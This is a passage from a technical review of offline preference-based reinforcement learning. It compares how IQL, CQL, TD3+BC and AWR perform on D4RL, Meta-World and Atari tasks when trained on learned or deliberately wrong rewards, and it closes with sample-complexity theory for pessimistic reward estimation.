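| Dataset | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
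| HalfCheetah medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the Hopper medium data, policies trained on each of the three wrong rewards scored higher than those trained on the true reward. Imitation cannot explain this, because behavior cloning scored only 53.3. The runs in the data lasted 457 steps on average, while the policy trained on zero rewards stayed upright for nearly all of the 1,000 steps allowed.

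These scores somewhat overstate what someone with only a wrong reward could expect, because Li and colleagues used information that person would not have. For each dataset and reward, they chose the solver's degree of pessimism by measuring the true return of trial policies. Even then, the choice could fail. PSPI with random rewards scored 101 on the Hopper medium-expert data during tuning but 59 in the final runs.

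### Pessimism as a constraint

Li and colleagues prove that a solver that is pessimistic enough about everything outside the data comes close to solving a constrained problem:

$$\max_\pi\; \hat J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}\big[(s_t,a_t)\text{ never occurs in the data}\big]\Big] = 0.$$

The policy should earn as much learned reward as it can without ever leaving the data. They call this tendency the survival instinct.

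Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the solver assigns a reward of −1 to every step outside the data. One policy, a steady gait, earns a true reward of 0.3 per step and stays within the data forever. A second and a third policy earn the same for ten steps, and then the second leaves the data and the third falls. The dataset contains such falls, marked as the end of the episode.

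| Reward in the dataset | Steady gait | Leaves the data after 10 steps | Falls after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 0 | −90 | 0 |
| random, 0.5 on average | 50 | −86 | 5 |
| negated, −0.3 per step | −30 | −93 | −3 |

The steady gait scores higher than leaving the data under every reward, because the losses assumed outside the data are larger than anything the wrong reward can add. A recorded fall, however, is within the data and earns zero reward from then on, so under the negated reward falling scores higher than both the steady gait and leaving the data.

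For this reason, Li and colleagues deleted the final transition of every fall from the Hopper and Walker2d datasets before training on wrong rewards. Falling then takes the policy outside the data. The ordinary two-stage pipeline keeps those transitions, so the strong Hopper results don't show that it would still produce a good policy if the learned reward were mostly negative. It might not, since Gao and colleagues' policies got much worse on some tasks when the reward model could output negative values.

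Survival in this sense requires planning. Cloning also chooses recorded actions, but a recorded action can lead to a state where the recordings end, and cloning does nothing to avoid such actions. A solver with a value function can propagate the expected loss back to earlier states and choose actions there that avoid it.

The proof covers ATAC, PSPI and several other pessimistic methods, provided the data include the states and actions the best policy would visit. It does not cover CQL, IQL or Decision Transformer.

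### Positive data bias

Staying within the data helps only if the data are of the right kind. Li and colleagues call a dataset positively biased if every policy that does well on a wrong reward while staying in the data also does well on the true reward. Let $\tilde r$ range over the wrong rewards under consideration, and let $\Pi(\tilde r)$ be the policies that maximise $\tilde r$ without leaving the data. Apart from a small allowance for policies that only nearly do so, the dataset is $1/\epsilon$-positively biased if

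$$\max_{\tilde r}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi(\tilde r)}\;\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)\big] \le \epsilon.$$

The smaller the worst loss $\epsilon$, the stronger the bias. If the best policy produced all the data, following it is the only way to stay within the data, so the loss is zero and the bias is infinite. Data from an expert who occasionally makes a bad mistake doesn't guarantee a strong bias, because the mistakes are in the data too and a wrong reward can favour them.

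Since nobody can check every policy, Li and colleagues estimate the bias by training a solver on the three wrong rewards and taking the worst true return:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\; 0\}},$$

where $\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return. With normalised scores and $\hat J^* = 100$, ATAC's worst score of 91.5 on Hopper medium gives 100/8.5, or about 12. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, the worst score of 41.0 gives 1.7. On Hopper expert, every wrong reward led to a score above 100, so the denominator is zero and the estimate is infinite.

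The estimate also depends on the solver. CQL's worst score on Hopper medium was 36.9, which gives an estimate of only 1.6, compared with 12 for ATAC on the same dataset. A high value shows that the data can make up for a bad reward, but a low value may only mean that the solver didn't use the data well.

### Length bias

The most common source of positive bias in these benchmarks is length bias, where longer recordings have higher true returns. A Hopper recording is long when the robot did not fall, and in the medium dataset the normalised score is almost proportional to episode length. A policy that avoids running out of data must avoid falling, and a Hopper that doesn't fall mostly moves forward, because the upright robots in the recordings do.

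The medium-replay data for Hopper come from many half-trained policies, some of which keep the robot upright without moving it far. ATAC with a negated reward kept the robot upright for 910 steps on average but scored only 48.1. When the data include both good and bad ways to stay upright, the algorithm can only tell them apart by the reward.

HalfCheetah has no length bias because all of its episodes last 1,000 steps. On the medium-expert data, medium and expert behaviour both survive, and a negated reward favours the worse of the two. With that reward, ATAC, PSPI and CQL all scored between 41 and 43, close to the 40.7 of the medium recordings, and IQL scored 38. Cloning scored much higher, at 67.9. Decision Transformer scored 78 with the negated reward and 79 with the true one, so it made almost no use of the reward on this dataset.

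In Meta-World, a good policy finishes quickly, so successful recordings are the short ones. Li and colleagues ended each episode at success and marked that state as terminal, which they analyze as staying at the goal forever. Failed attempts timed out after 500 steps and were not marked as terminal. A pessimistic solver then treats the time-out as the point where the data runs out, and success as a safe place to stay. On the peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded in 82% of trials with the true reward and 92% with the negated reward, compared with 58% for behavior cloning. Without the terminal marks, all recordings would last 500 steps, and they say the length bias would generally disappear.

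More varied data raise the best return that a solver can reach with the right reward, but they also contain more bad behaviour that it could learn from a wrong one. Whoever collects the data can therefore limit bad behaviour by leaving it out. On 16 tasks from a safety benchmark, Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe transition and ran ATAC without any safety information. The policies stayed within the safety limit on nine tasks. The bias toward recorded behaviour can also work against the user, because relabelling the data with a better reward cannot easily correct a habit that runs through all the recordings.

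### How CQL and IQL respond

Li and colleagues found IQL more robust to wrong rewards than CQL. They write that CQL almost completely fails on all Walker2d datasets with wrong rewards, but they also report that every solver reached expert level on the Walker2d expert data. Their detailed CQL scores show which statement holds for each dataset.

| Dataset | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated | True reward, falls deleted |
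|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d medium | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 74.1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 109.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 28.0 | −0.2 |
| Walker2d expert | 108.3 | 108.2 | 108.0 | 108.1 | 108.3 |
| Hopper medium | 85.0 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 | 46.3 |
| Hopper expert | 101.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 66.0 | 0.6 |

With the wrong rewards, CQL fails on the non-expert Walker2d datasets (on the random data, it scored 4 even with the true reward) but not on the expert one. The wrong rewards may have done little damage of their own, because CQL collapsed just as badly when the experimenters deleted the falls and kept the true reward (last column).

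Li and colleagues suggest that CQL's value estimates become unstable without end-of-episode marks. This would fit the first three rows, but it can't be the whole explanation. The Walker2d expert runs last 999 steps on average, so that dataset has hardly any falls, yet CQL did well on it. Perhaps those runs are so alike that unstable values do little harm to the policy.

The deletion also hurt IQL. On Walker2d medium, its score with the true reward fell from 78.4 to 39.3, yet it scored 62.8 with zero rewards, 72.0 with random ones and 53.3 with negated ones. IQL falls back on imitation when the reward is uninformative. CQL scored between 1 and 15 under the same conditions, so IQL still ranked above it.

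HalfCheetah gives a cleaner test of CQL because it has no falls. With zero rewards, CQL scored 43.2 on the medium data and 34.2 on medium-replay, while cloning scored 42.2 and 35.9. CQL imitated the data, as the exact solution predicts. By contrast, Shin and colleagues found that CQL with zero rewards did worse on medium-replay than acting at random.

The weight of the penalty probably explains much of the disagreement. Shin and colleagues list a coefficient of 5 for CQL. Li and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 100 on this dataset and kept 100 for each of the wrong rewards but 0.1 for the true one. A user who has only a learned reward does not know whether to use a heavy or a light penalty.

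### Filling in missing rewards

A constant reward can also be deliberate. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 transitions with rewards from the task it cares about, and a million transitions without rewards from other tasks. As Li and colleagues describe it, *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives every unlabelled transition the minimum reward, which is zero if rewards run from 0 to 1.

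Giving unlabelled transitions zero reward can understate their true reward but never overstate it, so it creates no false rewards for the solver to exploit. The extra data still show which states actions lead to, and they may supply the middle of a path whose rewarded end is in the labelled part. The zero labels are nearly correct if most of the unlabelled data would have earned nothing in the new task, but if those data include the best behaviour available, that behaviour is wrongly given zero reward too.

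A reward of zero is safe in this sense only when it is the lowest reward. With a tanh reward model, zero is in the middle of the range, so unlabelled transitions with that reward would look better than many labelled ones.

### What a high score shows about the reward

Li and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely train each solver on wrong rewards as well, to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the data. This requires more training runs but no preference labels.

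Some published results look less impressive next to zero-reward runs. On the Walker2d medium-expert data, IQL scored between 108 and 110 with the true reward and with both of Rajaram and colleagues' reward models. Li and colleagues got 106 from IQL with zero rewards, so those scores are almost no evidence about the reward models. On the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert data for HalfCheetah, Li and colleagues' zero-reward CQL policies averaged 52.9. Pang and colleagues reported 48.3 for the per-step network and 60.9 for the conditional diffusion reward. The per-step network may therefore have added nothing, though the diffusion reward probably helped. Gaps of a few points mean little, because the implementations differ and the zero-reward runs were tuned on the true return.

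One remedy is to keep only the tasks where the reward matters. For each task, Shin and colleagues measured how far AWR's result with the true reward exceeded the best of three reward-free results (average reward, zero reward and random policy). They divided this difference by the gap between the true-reward result and the worst of the three, and kept tasks where the ratio was above 20%. Five remained: the two mazes, a traffic-merging task, HalfCheetah random and one kitchen task.

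On HalfCheetah medium-replay, the loss was 4.6% for AWR, but the same formula gives 73% for CQL, so the selection holds only for the solver used to make it. The rule can also accept weak tasks. On HalfCheetah random, AWR earned 11 with the true reward and −48 with a zero reward. That difference is tiny, because the same robot earns about 4,000 after training on medium data.

Shin and colleagues also designed new tasks in which one dataset has to serve several purposes. They used the trips around an open area that produced the counter-clockwise orbit to teach clockwise circles and a "Z" as well. In a maze, the policy has to reach the goal while avoiding a forbidden region, which it learned about from 25 comparisons. From the same random swings of a pole on a cart, one policy learned to spin the pole clockwise for 128 of 200 steps and another learned to spin it counter-clockwise for 190, up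 from about 72 steps in each direction in the data. No policy that ignores the reward could satisfy both opposite preferences.

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) object in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that studies on earlier datasets of this kind used at most 100 preference labels. They built new datasets from Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robots, and tested with 500 or more labels. The table shows the percentage success rates of policies that IQL trained on their medium-replay data, using either the true reward or an ordinary per-step reward network trained on 500 labels.

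| Task | True reward | Per-step network |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button from above | 88 | 10 |
| Close a box | 93 | 10 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 79 | 25 |
| Pull a lever | 98 | 51 |
| Open a drawer | 100 | 98 |

The comparison contains no wrong-reward run, but the low scores provide similar evidence. If staying within the data were enough to close the box, a policy trained with a mediocre reward would have scored above 10%. The drawer scores could be due to either a good reward model or an easy dataset. The recording rules also matter, because Meta-World data can acquire a positive bias when episodes end at success.

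Despite these warnings, researchers still use D4RL to test learned rewards. Pang and colleagues and Rajaram and colleagues used it in 2025, and Zhou and Biyik did in 2026. Zhou and Biyik's five methods gave nearly equal results, as one would expect if the policy depends mostly on the data rather than the learned reward.

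## Which solver gives the best policy from the same learned reward?

Most studies that train policies on preference-learned rewards use implicit Q-learning (IQL). The largest comparison supports using IQL when the reward model is simple. On running and hopping robots, IQL loses about a tenth of its score when a learned reward replaces the true one, while conservative Q-learning (CQL) loses more than a third. A later rerun with a different kind of reward model nearly closed the gap on those robots, so the ranking of solvers also depends on the reward model.

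| Study | Solvers trained on learned rewards |
|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues (2023) | AWR, with CQL as a comparison |
| Kim and colleagues (2023) | IQL |
| Yuan and colleagues (2024) | IQL, CQL, TD3+BC |
| Gao and colleagues (2024) | IQL, AWAC |
| Choi and colleagues (2024) | IQL |
| Tu and colleagues (2024) | their own method, built on Decision Transformer |
| Pang and colleagues (2025) | IQL, CQL, TD3+BC, and the method of Tu and colleagues |
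| Rajaram and colleagues (2025) | IQL |
| Zhou and Biyik (2026) | IQL |

Habit probably explains part of this. After Kim and colleagues published scores with IQL, anyone comparing a new reward model with theirs had a reason to use the same solver. IQL also suits an uncertain reward, because it never needs the value of an action missing from the dataset and usually rescales the rewards before training. Shin and colleagues say they chose advantage-weighted regression (AWR) because it worked across their different tasks.

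### One set of labels, three solvers

Yuan and colleagues ran the largest comparison. About 100 paid workers, aged 18 to 45 and with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics, compared pairs of clips. Each worker received a task description, judging criteria and five examples the researchers had labelled and explained. The researchers also mixed in pairs they had labelled themselves and discarded work that agreed with those labels too rarely. In a trial on a driving task, the examples and the filtering each raised accuracy, and agreement with the researchers' labels reached 98%.

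Yuan and colleagues then fitted two reward models to the labels, a simple per-step network and a transformer, and trained IQL, CQL and TD3+BC on each relabelled dataset with three random seeds. They repeated this with scripted labels, which a program assigns by comparing the true rewards of the two clips. They took the solvers and their settings from the public library described in *CORL* (Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues, 2022), which has published benchmark results on D4RL.

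The table shows normalised scores averaged over nine MuJoCo datasets (running and hopping robots), six AntMaze datasets (a four-legged robot in a maze) and nine Adroit datasets (a robot hand).

| Tasks | Solver | True reward | Crowd labels, simple network | Crowd labels, transformer | Scripted labels, simple network | Scripted labels, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | IQL | 81.6 | 73.3 | 69.1 | 73.7 | 69.9 |
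| MuJoCo | CQL | 78.3 | 50.1 | 55.7 | 50.9 | 52.1 |
| MuJoCo | TD3+BC | 76.5 | 51.9 | 71.8 | 74.8 | 63.3 |
| AntMaze | IQL | 57.2 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 58.9 | 57.7 |
| AntMaze | CQL | 50.7 | 37.1 | 50.1 | 29.3 | 45.6 |
| AntMaze | TD3+BC | 19.3 | 23.8 | 25.4 | 28.4 | 21.6 |
| Adroit | IQL | 59.4 | 49.3 | 54.1 | 53.5 | 55.4 |
| Adroit | CQL | 2.1 | 40.2 | 42.2 | 42.4 | 41.6 |
| Adroit | TD3+BC | 14.2 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 5.4 |

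When the reward model is the simple network trained on crowd labels, IQL averages about 60 across all 24 datasets, compared with about 43 for CQL and about 26 for TD3+BC. TD3+BC scores slightly higher than IQL on the MuJoCo tasks when the reward model is the transformer trained on crowd labels, but IQL is the only solver that never fails badly on a whole group of tasks.

On MuJoCo, the three solvers score within about five points of each other with the true reward. With learned rewards, most of the difference between them comes from a few datasets. On the medium-replay data for Hopper, CQL scores 95.1 with the true reward and 1.8 with the simple network's reward, while IQL scores 97.4 and 87.1. That dataset accounts for more than a third of CQL's average drop in score, and three others (Walker2d medium-replay, Hopper medium-expert and HalfCheetah medium-expert) account for half. On the remaining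 five, CQL loses between 3 and 17 points.

The pattern reverses on the robot hand, where CQL does far better with learned rewards than with the true one. The difference comes entirely from the three datasets of expert behaviour, where CQL averages about −0.5 with the true reward and 114 with the simple network's reward. On the six datasets of human demonstrations and their imitations, it averages 3.4 with either reward. The learned reward therefore helped CQL only to reproduce an expert, which it had failed to do with the true reward. The library's CQL settings for Adroit are also suboptimal, so CQL's average of 2.1 with the true reward across all nine datasets is a weak baseline.

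TD3+BC does the reverse on one of the same datasets. On expert recordings of the hand turning a pen, its score drops from 122.5 with the true reward to 11.5 with the simple network's reward, while CQL's score rises from −1.4 to 121.1. The same learned reward can therefore look excellent or useless on a single dataset, depending on the solver.

### Copying errors in the published scores

Yuan and colleagues report the same scores for TD3+BC and IQL with the true reward on the three Walker2d datasets (80.91, 82.15 and 111.72). The standard deviations also match, so one set of results must be a copy of the other.

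The averages show that the TD3+BC rows are the copies. The nine printed TD3+BC scores average 76.05, but the printed average is 76.45. Pang and colleagues give different true-reward scores for TD3+BC on the three datasets (82.71, 85.62 and 110.03), and with these the average is exactly 76.45. The average in the table above is therefore correct.

A second likely error matters more for CQL. Yuan and colleagues probably swapped two of its medium-replay scores with the transformer and crowd labels. They report 53.0 on Hopper and 1.82 on Walker2d, with no variation between seeds on Walker2d. Elsewhere in their results, CQL's failed Hopper policies score about 2 and a failed Walker2d policy scores −0.3. When Pang and colleagues repeated the experiment, CQL scored 1.8 on Hopper and 38.2 on Walker2d. If the scores were swapped, the transformer did not prevent the collapse on Hopper, and CQL collapsed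 there with both reward models and both kinds of label.

### Crowd labels against scripted labels

Scripted labels contain no human error, so comparing them with crowd labels shows how much of the damage comes from the labellers. On MuJoCo, almost none of it does for IQL and CQL with the simple network. IQL scores 73.3 with crowd labels and 73.7 with scripted ones, and CQL scores 50.1 and 50.9. CQL's loss of 28 points must therefore arise after labelling, when the network turns comparisons into rewards and CQL trains a policy on them.

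TD3+BC is more sensitive to whether the labels are crowdsourced or scripted, but the two studies agree on which labels work better only for the simple network. With that network, it scores 51.9 with crowd labels and 74.8 with scripted ones, and Pang and colleagues found a similar difference (45.9 against 73.1). With the transformer, Yuan and colleagues found that crowd labels gave higher scores than scripted ones (71.8 against 63.3), while Pang and colleagues found the opposite (51.8 against 63.6).

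One possible cause is the average learned reward, since TD3+BC imitates the dataset less when that average is close to zero. The crowd labels and the scripted labels could easily produce reward networks with different averages. Neither study reports these averages, though they would be simple to check.

Yuan and colleagues argue that people can judge a clip as a whole, while scripted labels tend to be short-sighted. Their driving experiment gives this argument some support. They designed the true reward over several rounds, and it had eight parts, including 20 points for reaching the goal, −40 for a collision and a small penalty for each time step. The dataset had 800 trajectories from a mediocre driver and 200 from an expert. IQL reached the goal in the following share of trials.

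| Driving task | Designed reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise on a three-lane road | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Turn left at a junction | 53% | 52% | 70% |
| Cope with cars cutting in | 85% | 81% | 80% |

The average is 70% for the designed reward and 71% for crowd labels. The crowd-trained policy drove slightly slower and more smoothly. In one example left turn, it waits behind a stopped car that the other policy hits. Most of the benefit comes from that one task. The experiment used only IQL, so it doesn't show how CQL would drive.

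### CQL on Atari games

Yuan and colleagues used only CQL for five Atari games. They used a discrete-action version from another library, with the same settings for every reward. They chose medium-skill recordings because imitation alone would be enough on expert recordings. The table gives game scores with standard deviations over three seeds.

| Game | True reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
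|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78 ± 8 | 62 ± 8 | 65 ± 11 |
| Breakout | 80 ± 42 | 3 ± 1 | 34 ± 11 |
| Enduro | 197 ± 5 | 190 ± 8 | 192 ± 8 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Qbert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |

Crowd labels give the higher score in all five games, but the difference is large only in Breakout and Qbert. In Boxing, Enduro and Pong it is much smaller than the variation between seeds. CQL did not collapse with crowd labels in any game, although it lost more than half its score in Breakout. This result is more useful for choosing a solver than the score differences between labels. The Atari reward network had no tanh at its output, so its rewards could go beyond the range of −1 to 1 that limited the robot tasks. However, the two sets of experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference in results to the tanh alone.

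### AWR and CQL in a maze

Shin and colleagues compared AWR with CQL on rewards learned in the same way. They used five methods to choose which pairs to label. One picks pairs at random, and the other four look for pairs on which the reward model is uncertain. They measured uncertainty with either an ensemble of networks or dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network. For each method, they measured how often the reward model predicted the right answer for pairs outside its training data.

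The table shows results for the medium-sized maze (Maze2D) after ten rounds of labelling, averaged over three seeds. A policy scores 100 if it matches what the same solver achieves with the true reward, and 0 if it matches a random policy.

| How the pairs were chosen | Accuracy on new pairs | AWR | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| at random | 69% | 71.6 | 41.1 |
| ensemble, disagreement | 78% | 86.4 | 33.1 |
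| ensemble, information gain | 82% | 71.0 | 115.4 |
| dropout, disagreement | 80% | 52.6 | 1.6 |
| dropout, information gain | 76% | 44.4 | 34.5 |

The reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of the policy's score with either AWR or CQL. AWR learns its second-best policy from the least accurate reward model, and CQL learns a policy barely better than random from the second most accurate. Across the five rows, the correlation between accuracy and score is about 0.01 for AWR and 0.34 for CQL. Five rows with three seeds each are too few to establish that a correlation is zero, but choosing the reward model by accuracy would not have helped with AWR.

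The best-scoring reward also differs between solvers. AWR scores highest with ensemble disagreement, while CQL scores highest with ensemble information gain, which even beats its score with the true reward. With dropout disagreement in the smaller maze, CQL scores 102.3 and AWR scores 88.0. Shin and colleagues suspect a complex interaction between the solver and how pairs are chosen. Chance is a simpler possible explanation, since scores can range from 1.6 to 115.4 over three seeds.

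On Hopper, too, an accurate reward model does not guarantee a good policy. With ensemble disagreement, the reward model is 97% accurate on new pairs after ten rounds, yet CQL scores only 28.7, compared with 77.5 for AWR.

These percentages favor AWR because they compare each solver with its own result under the true reward. In the medium maze, AWR still has the higher true return. Its score of 86.4 corresponds to about 122, and CQL's 33.1 to about 66. On poor data, CQL can have the higher return despite its lower percentage. When trained with the true reward on random HalfCheetah data, CQL reaches a return of 3,141 and AWR reaches 11. On random Hopper data, the returns are 969 and 123. The Hopper comparison doesn't specify its dataset, but if it used the random data, CQL's 28.7 would be a return of about 290 and AWR's 77.5 only about 100. AWR loses less with a learned reward partly because,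 on such data, it learns so little from the true reward.

### Possible reasons for CQL's failures

Unlucky seeds cannot explain the collapse on Hopper medium-replay. Yuan and colleagues got 1.8 with the simple network in all three runs, and Pang and colleagues averaged 2.3 over five, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Labelling errors cannot explain it either, since scripted labels gave 2.1 and 2.3 in the two studies. The published experiments directly test only these two explanations.

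Luck does affect the scores on Walker2d medium-replay. Yuan and colleagues report a mean of 20.6 and a standard deviation of 36.3, which is what one run near 62 and two near zero would produce. TD3+BC's result on Walker2d medium-expert, 74.5 ± 59.1, fits two good runs and one failure. The average of three such runs is not close to the score of any of them.

The scale of the reward may explain some of the other losses. The library keeps the weight of CQL's penalty fixed for the running and hopping robots. A good HalfCheetah policy trained on medium data earns about 5.5 per step under the true reward, while a network that ends in tanh can give at most 1. The same penalty is then at least five times as large relative to the reward, which should push CQL towards imitation. CQL's HalfCheetah scores with the simple network are consistent with this. They are 43.4, 41.9 and 62.7 on the medium, medium-replay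 and medium-expert data, compared with 42.2, 35.9 and 67.9 for the cloned policies of Li and colleagues.

Reward scale could also explain the reversal on the robot hand. An expert's true return on the hammer task is around 12,800 over 200 steps, or 64 per step. A penalty with a fixed weight may be too weak to keep the policy near the data when rewards are that large. When the reward is at most 1, the penalty dominates and the policy imitates the data, which is enough when the data comes from an expert.

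However, too heavy a penalty cannot by itself explain CQL's score of 1.8 on Hopper. Cloned policies scored 26.7 on that dataset, so a CQL policy that only imitated the data would have scored much higher. Either the policy must have moved away from the typical behaviour in the data, or training must have failed.

CQL may have collapsed on the medium-replay data because it learned to fall early. The simple network can assign negative rewards, so a policy can collect more learned reward by falling and ending the run. The medium-replay data include many early falls from the first stages of training, which CQL could copy. CQL scored 54.7 with the same kind of reward on the medium data, where runs last 457 steps on average. It also avoided the collapse on medium-replay with Pang and colleagues' diffusion rewards, which are never negative. IQL's result fits this explanation less well, because IQL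 scored 87.1 on medium-replay with the simple network's reward. If falling earned the most learned reward, IQL should have been affected too, although staying close to the recorded actions may have protected it.

The solver might instead be joining overrated steps from different recordings into a path that nobody judged. Medium-replay data offer the most opportunity for this because they come from many different policies. IQL can also join steps this way, but it uses only the values of recorded actions, whereas CQL's target includes actions that its own policy proposes. Computing the collapsed policy's return under the learned reward would test this explanation. A high return would mean that CQL had found and exploited an error in the reward, and a low one would mean that it had failed to maximize even the learned reward. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Pang and colleagues report this return.

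Settings affect all of these explanations. Yuan and colleagues reused settings that the library's developers had chosen for true rewards, and Pang and colleagues followed them. Shin and colleagues took their CQL settings from one of CQL's authors but adjusted the length of AWR's training to their own tasks. No study retuned CQL for each learned reward, so its results show how it performs with inherited settings, not the best it can do. The same is true of the other two solvers, although IQL's usual rescaling of rewards makes inherited settings safer. Retuning with only a learned reward would also be difficult, because comparing trial policies requires the true return or more human judgement.

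A small experiment would separate several of these causes by training CQL on one fixed learned reward multiplied by 1, 5 and 25, with and without an added constant that makes every reward positive. If the constant prevented the collapse on Hopper and the multiplication prevented the losses on HalfCheetah, both problems would come from the reward's offset and scale, which the preference labels do not determine.

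### Better rewards narrow the gap

The 2024 ranking does not hold for every reward model. Pang and colleagues reran the three solvers on the same crowd labels with five seeds. With the simple network, IQL again led both other solvers on MuJoCo by 20 points or more. With their conditional diffusion reward, TD3+BC moved from last place to first, and all three solvers finished within four points of each other. On scripted labels, all three scored between 78 and 79 with their simpler diffusion reward.

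They also tested the method of Tu and colleagues, which is based on Decision Transformer and so stays close to whole recorded trajectories. With a simple reward network it averaged 81.5, about nine points above IQL with the same kind of network. Replacing that network with the diffusion reward added only one point. Staying close to recorded trajectories and using a better reward model seem to solve much the same problem on these robots, and combining them adds little. Pang and colleagues did not test newer general-purpose solvers such as ReBRAC, a refined version of TD3+BC.

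On the robot hand, the choice of solver still matters. Pang and colleagues left out the expert recordings, and on the six remaining datasets only IQL averaged more than a few points with any reward model. CQL averaged only 3.4 there even with the true reward, so a better reward model could hardly have improved its score.

Another experiment shows how much the simple network's reward depends on a solver that stays near the data. Pang and colleagues gave rewards learned from the offline datasets to PPO, an online algorithm that explores freely in the simulator. With the simple network trained on HalfCheetah medium-expert data, PPO's policy had a true return of about −2,570, far worse than standing still. With the true reward, PPO earned about 1,800. IQL, trained offline with the same kind of learned reward, scored 91.5 out of 100. Both diffusion rewards also led PPO to negative returns on that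 dataset. On Hopper medium-expert, though, they led to returns of about 2,700 and 2,200, compared with 900 for the simple network and 1,300 for the true reward.

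## How many preferences are needed, and about which trajectories?

On some simulated tasks, ten or fifteen comparisons were enough to train a good policy. The proven guarantees require far more comparisons, and they hold only if the data resemble the behaviour of the desired policy. In both theory and experiments, the choice of trajectories can matter more than the number of labels.

### Rewards that fit almost as well

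Minimising the cross-entropy loss yields the maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward, the one under which the observed labels are most probable. When there are few labels, many other rewards fit them nearly as well, but the two-stage pipeline passes only the best-fitting one to the solver.

Suppose labellers compare two kinds of run, Y and Z, with an ordinary run X. They prefer Y to X in 73 of 100 comparisons, so Y's best-fitting lead in summed reward is about 1. They compare Z with X only twice and prefer Z both times. A larger lead for Z always fits better, so its estimated lead rises to the largest value the model allows, say 3. A policy that maximises the estimated reward will therefore imitate Z, based on only two labels.

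If Z were really worse than X by 0.5, it would still win both comparisons 14% of the time. With twenty such runs, each compared only twice, there is a 95% chance that at least one wins both. Q-learning on a fixed dataset has the same weakness, because it takes the maximum over estimated values and so tends to select one that is too high by chance.

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, published in 2023, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved that a policy trained on the plain estimate can fail where a pessimistic version succeeds. The pessimistic version keeps a confidence set, which contains every candidate reward whose loss is within some slack $\zeta$ of the best:

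$$\mathcal R = \{\, r : \mathcal L(r) \le \mathcal L(\hat r) + \zeta \,\}.$$

The method scores each policy with the reward in the set that is least favourable to that policy, then picks the policy with the highest score. With a slack of 2, Y's lead over X can be between 0.56 and 1.46, and Z's lead over X between −0.62 and 3. Y has the better worst case, so the method picks Y. If Z was the best run, the method misses it until someone collects more labels about Z.

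Zhu, Jordan and Jiao assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so their confidence set is an ellipsoid around the estimated weights. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow any class of reward functions, including neural networks, and define the set through the loss as above. Their method, FREEHAND, returns the policy

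$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi\, \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big(J_r(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}[r(\tau)]\Big).$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the policy's return under reward $r$, and $\mu$ is a reference distribution of trajectories, normally the recorded ones. In the example, X was the reference. The subtraction is needed because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Without it, the least favourable reward could lower every trajectory's reward by the same constant, which the labels cannot determine.

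CQL and the other standard solvers have no counterpart to this step, since their pessimism does not cover the learned reward.

### What the guarantee depends on

Zhan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, FREEHAND's policy satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; C\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(M/\delta)}{N}}.$$

$N$ is the number of labelled pairs and $c$ is a constant. Because of the square root, halving the bound takes four times as many labels.

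$M$ is the number of distinguishable rewards in the chosen class. For a reward built from $d$ known features, $\log M$ and the number of labels needed both grow roughly in proportion to $d$.

The factor $\kappa$ reflects how little information a label gives when one trajectory is much better than the other. In the Bradley–Terry model, it is the inverse of the smallest slope of the preference probability over all possible gaps in return. If returns lie between 0 and 1, $\kappa$ is 5.1. If they lie between 0 and 5, it is 150, because the preference probability barely changes between gaps of 4 and 5 (98% and 99% in favour of the better trajectory). The required number of labels grows with $\kappa^2$, so widening the range from 1 to 5 multiplies that number by about 875. When each of $H$ steps can earn up to 1, $\kappa$ grows roughly as $e^H$.

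The remaining factor, $C$, measures coverage. Let $\Delta_r$ be the true difference in reward between two trajectories minus the difference according to a candidate $r$. Then

$$C = \max_r\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau^0\sim\pi^*,\,\tau^1\sim\mu}\,[\Delta_r]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled pairs}}\,[\Delta_r^2]}},$$

or zero if that is negative. It is large when some candidate reward is nearly right on the labelled pairs but badly underrates the best policy relative to the reference. If the recorded trajectories serve as the reference and no trajectory is more than ten times as likely under the best policy as in the data, $C$ is at most $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

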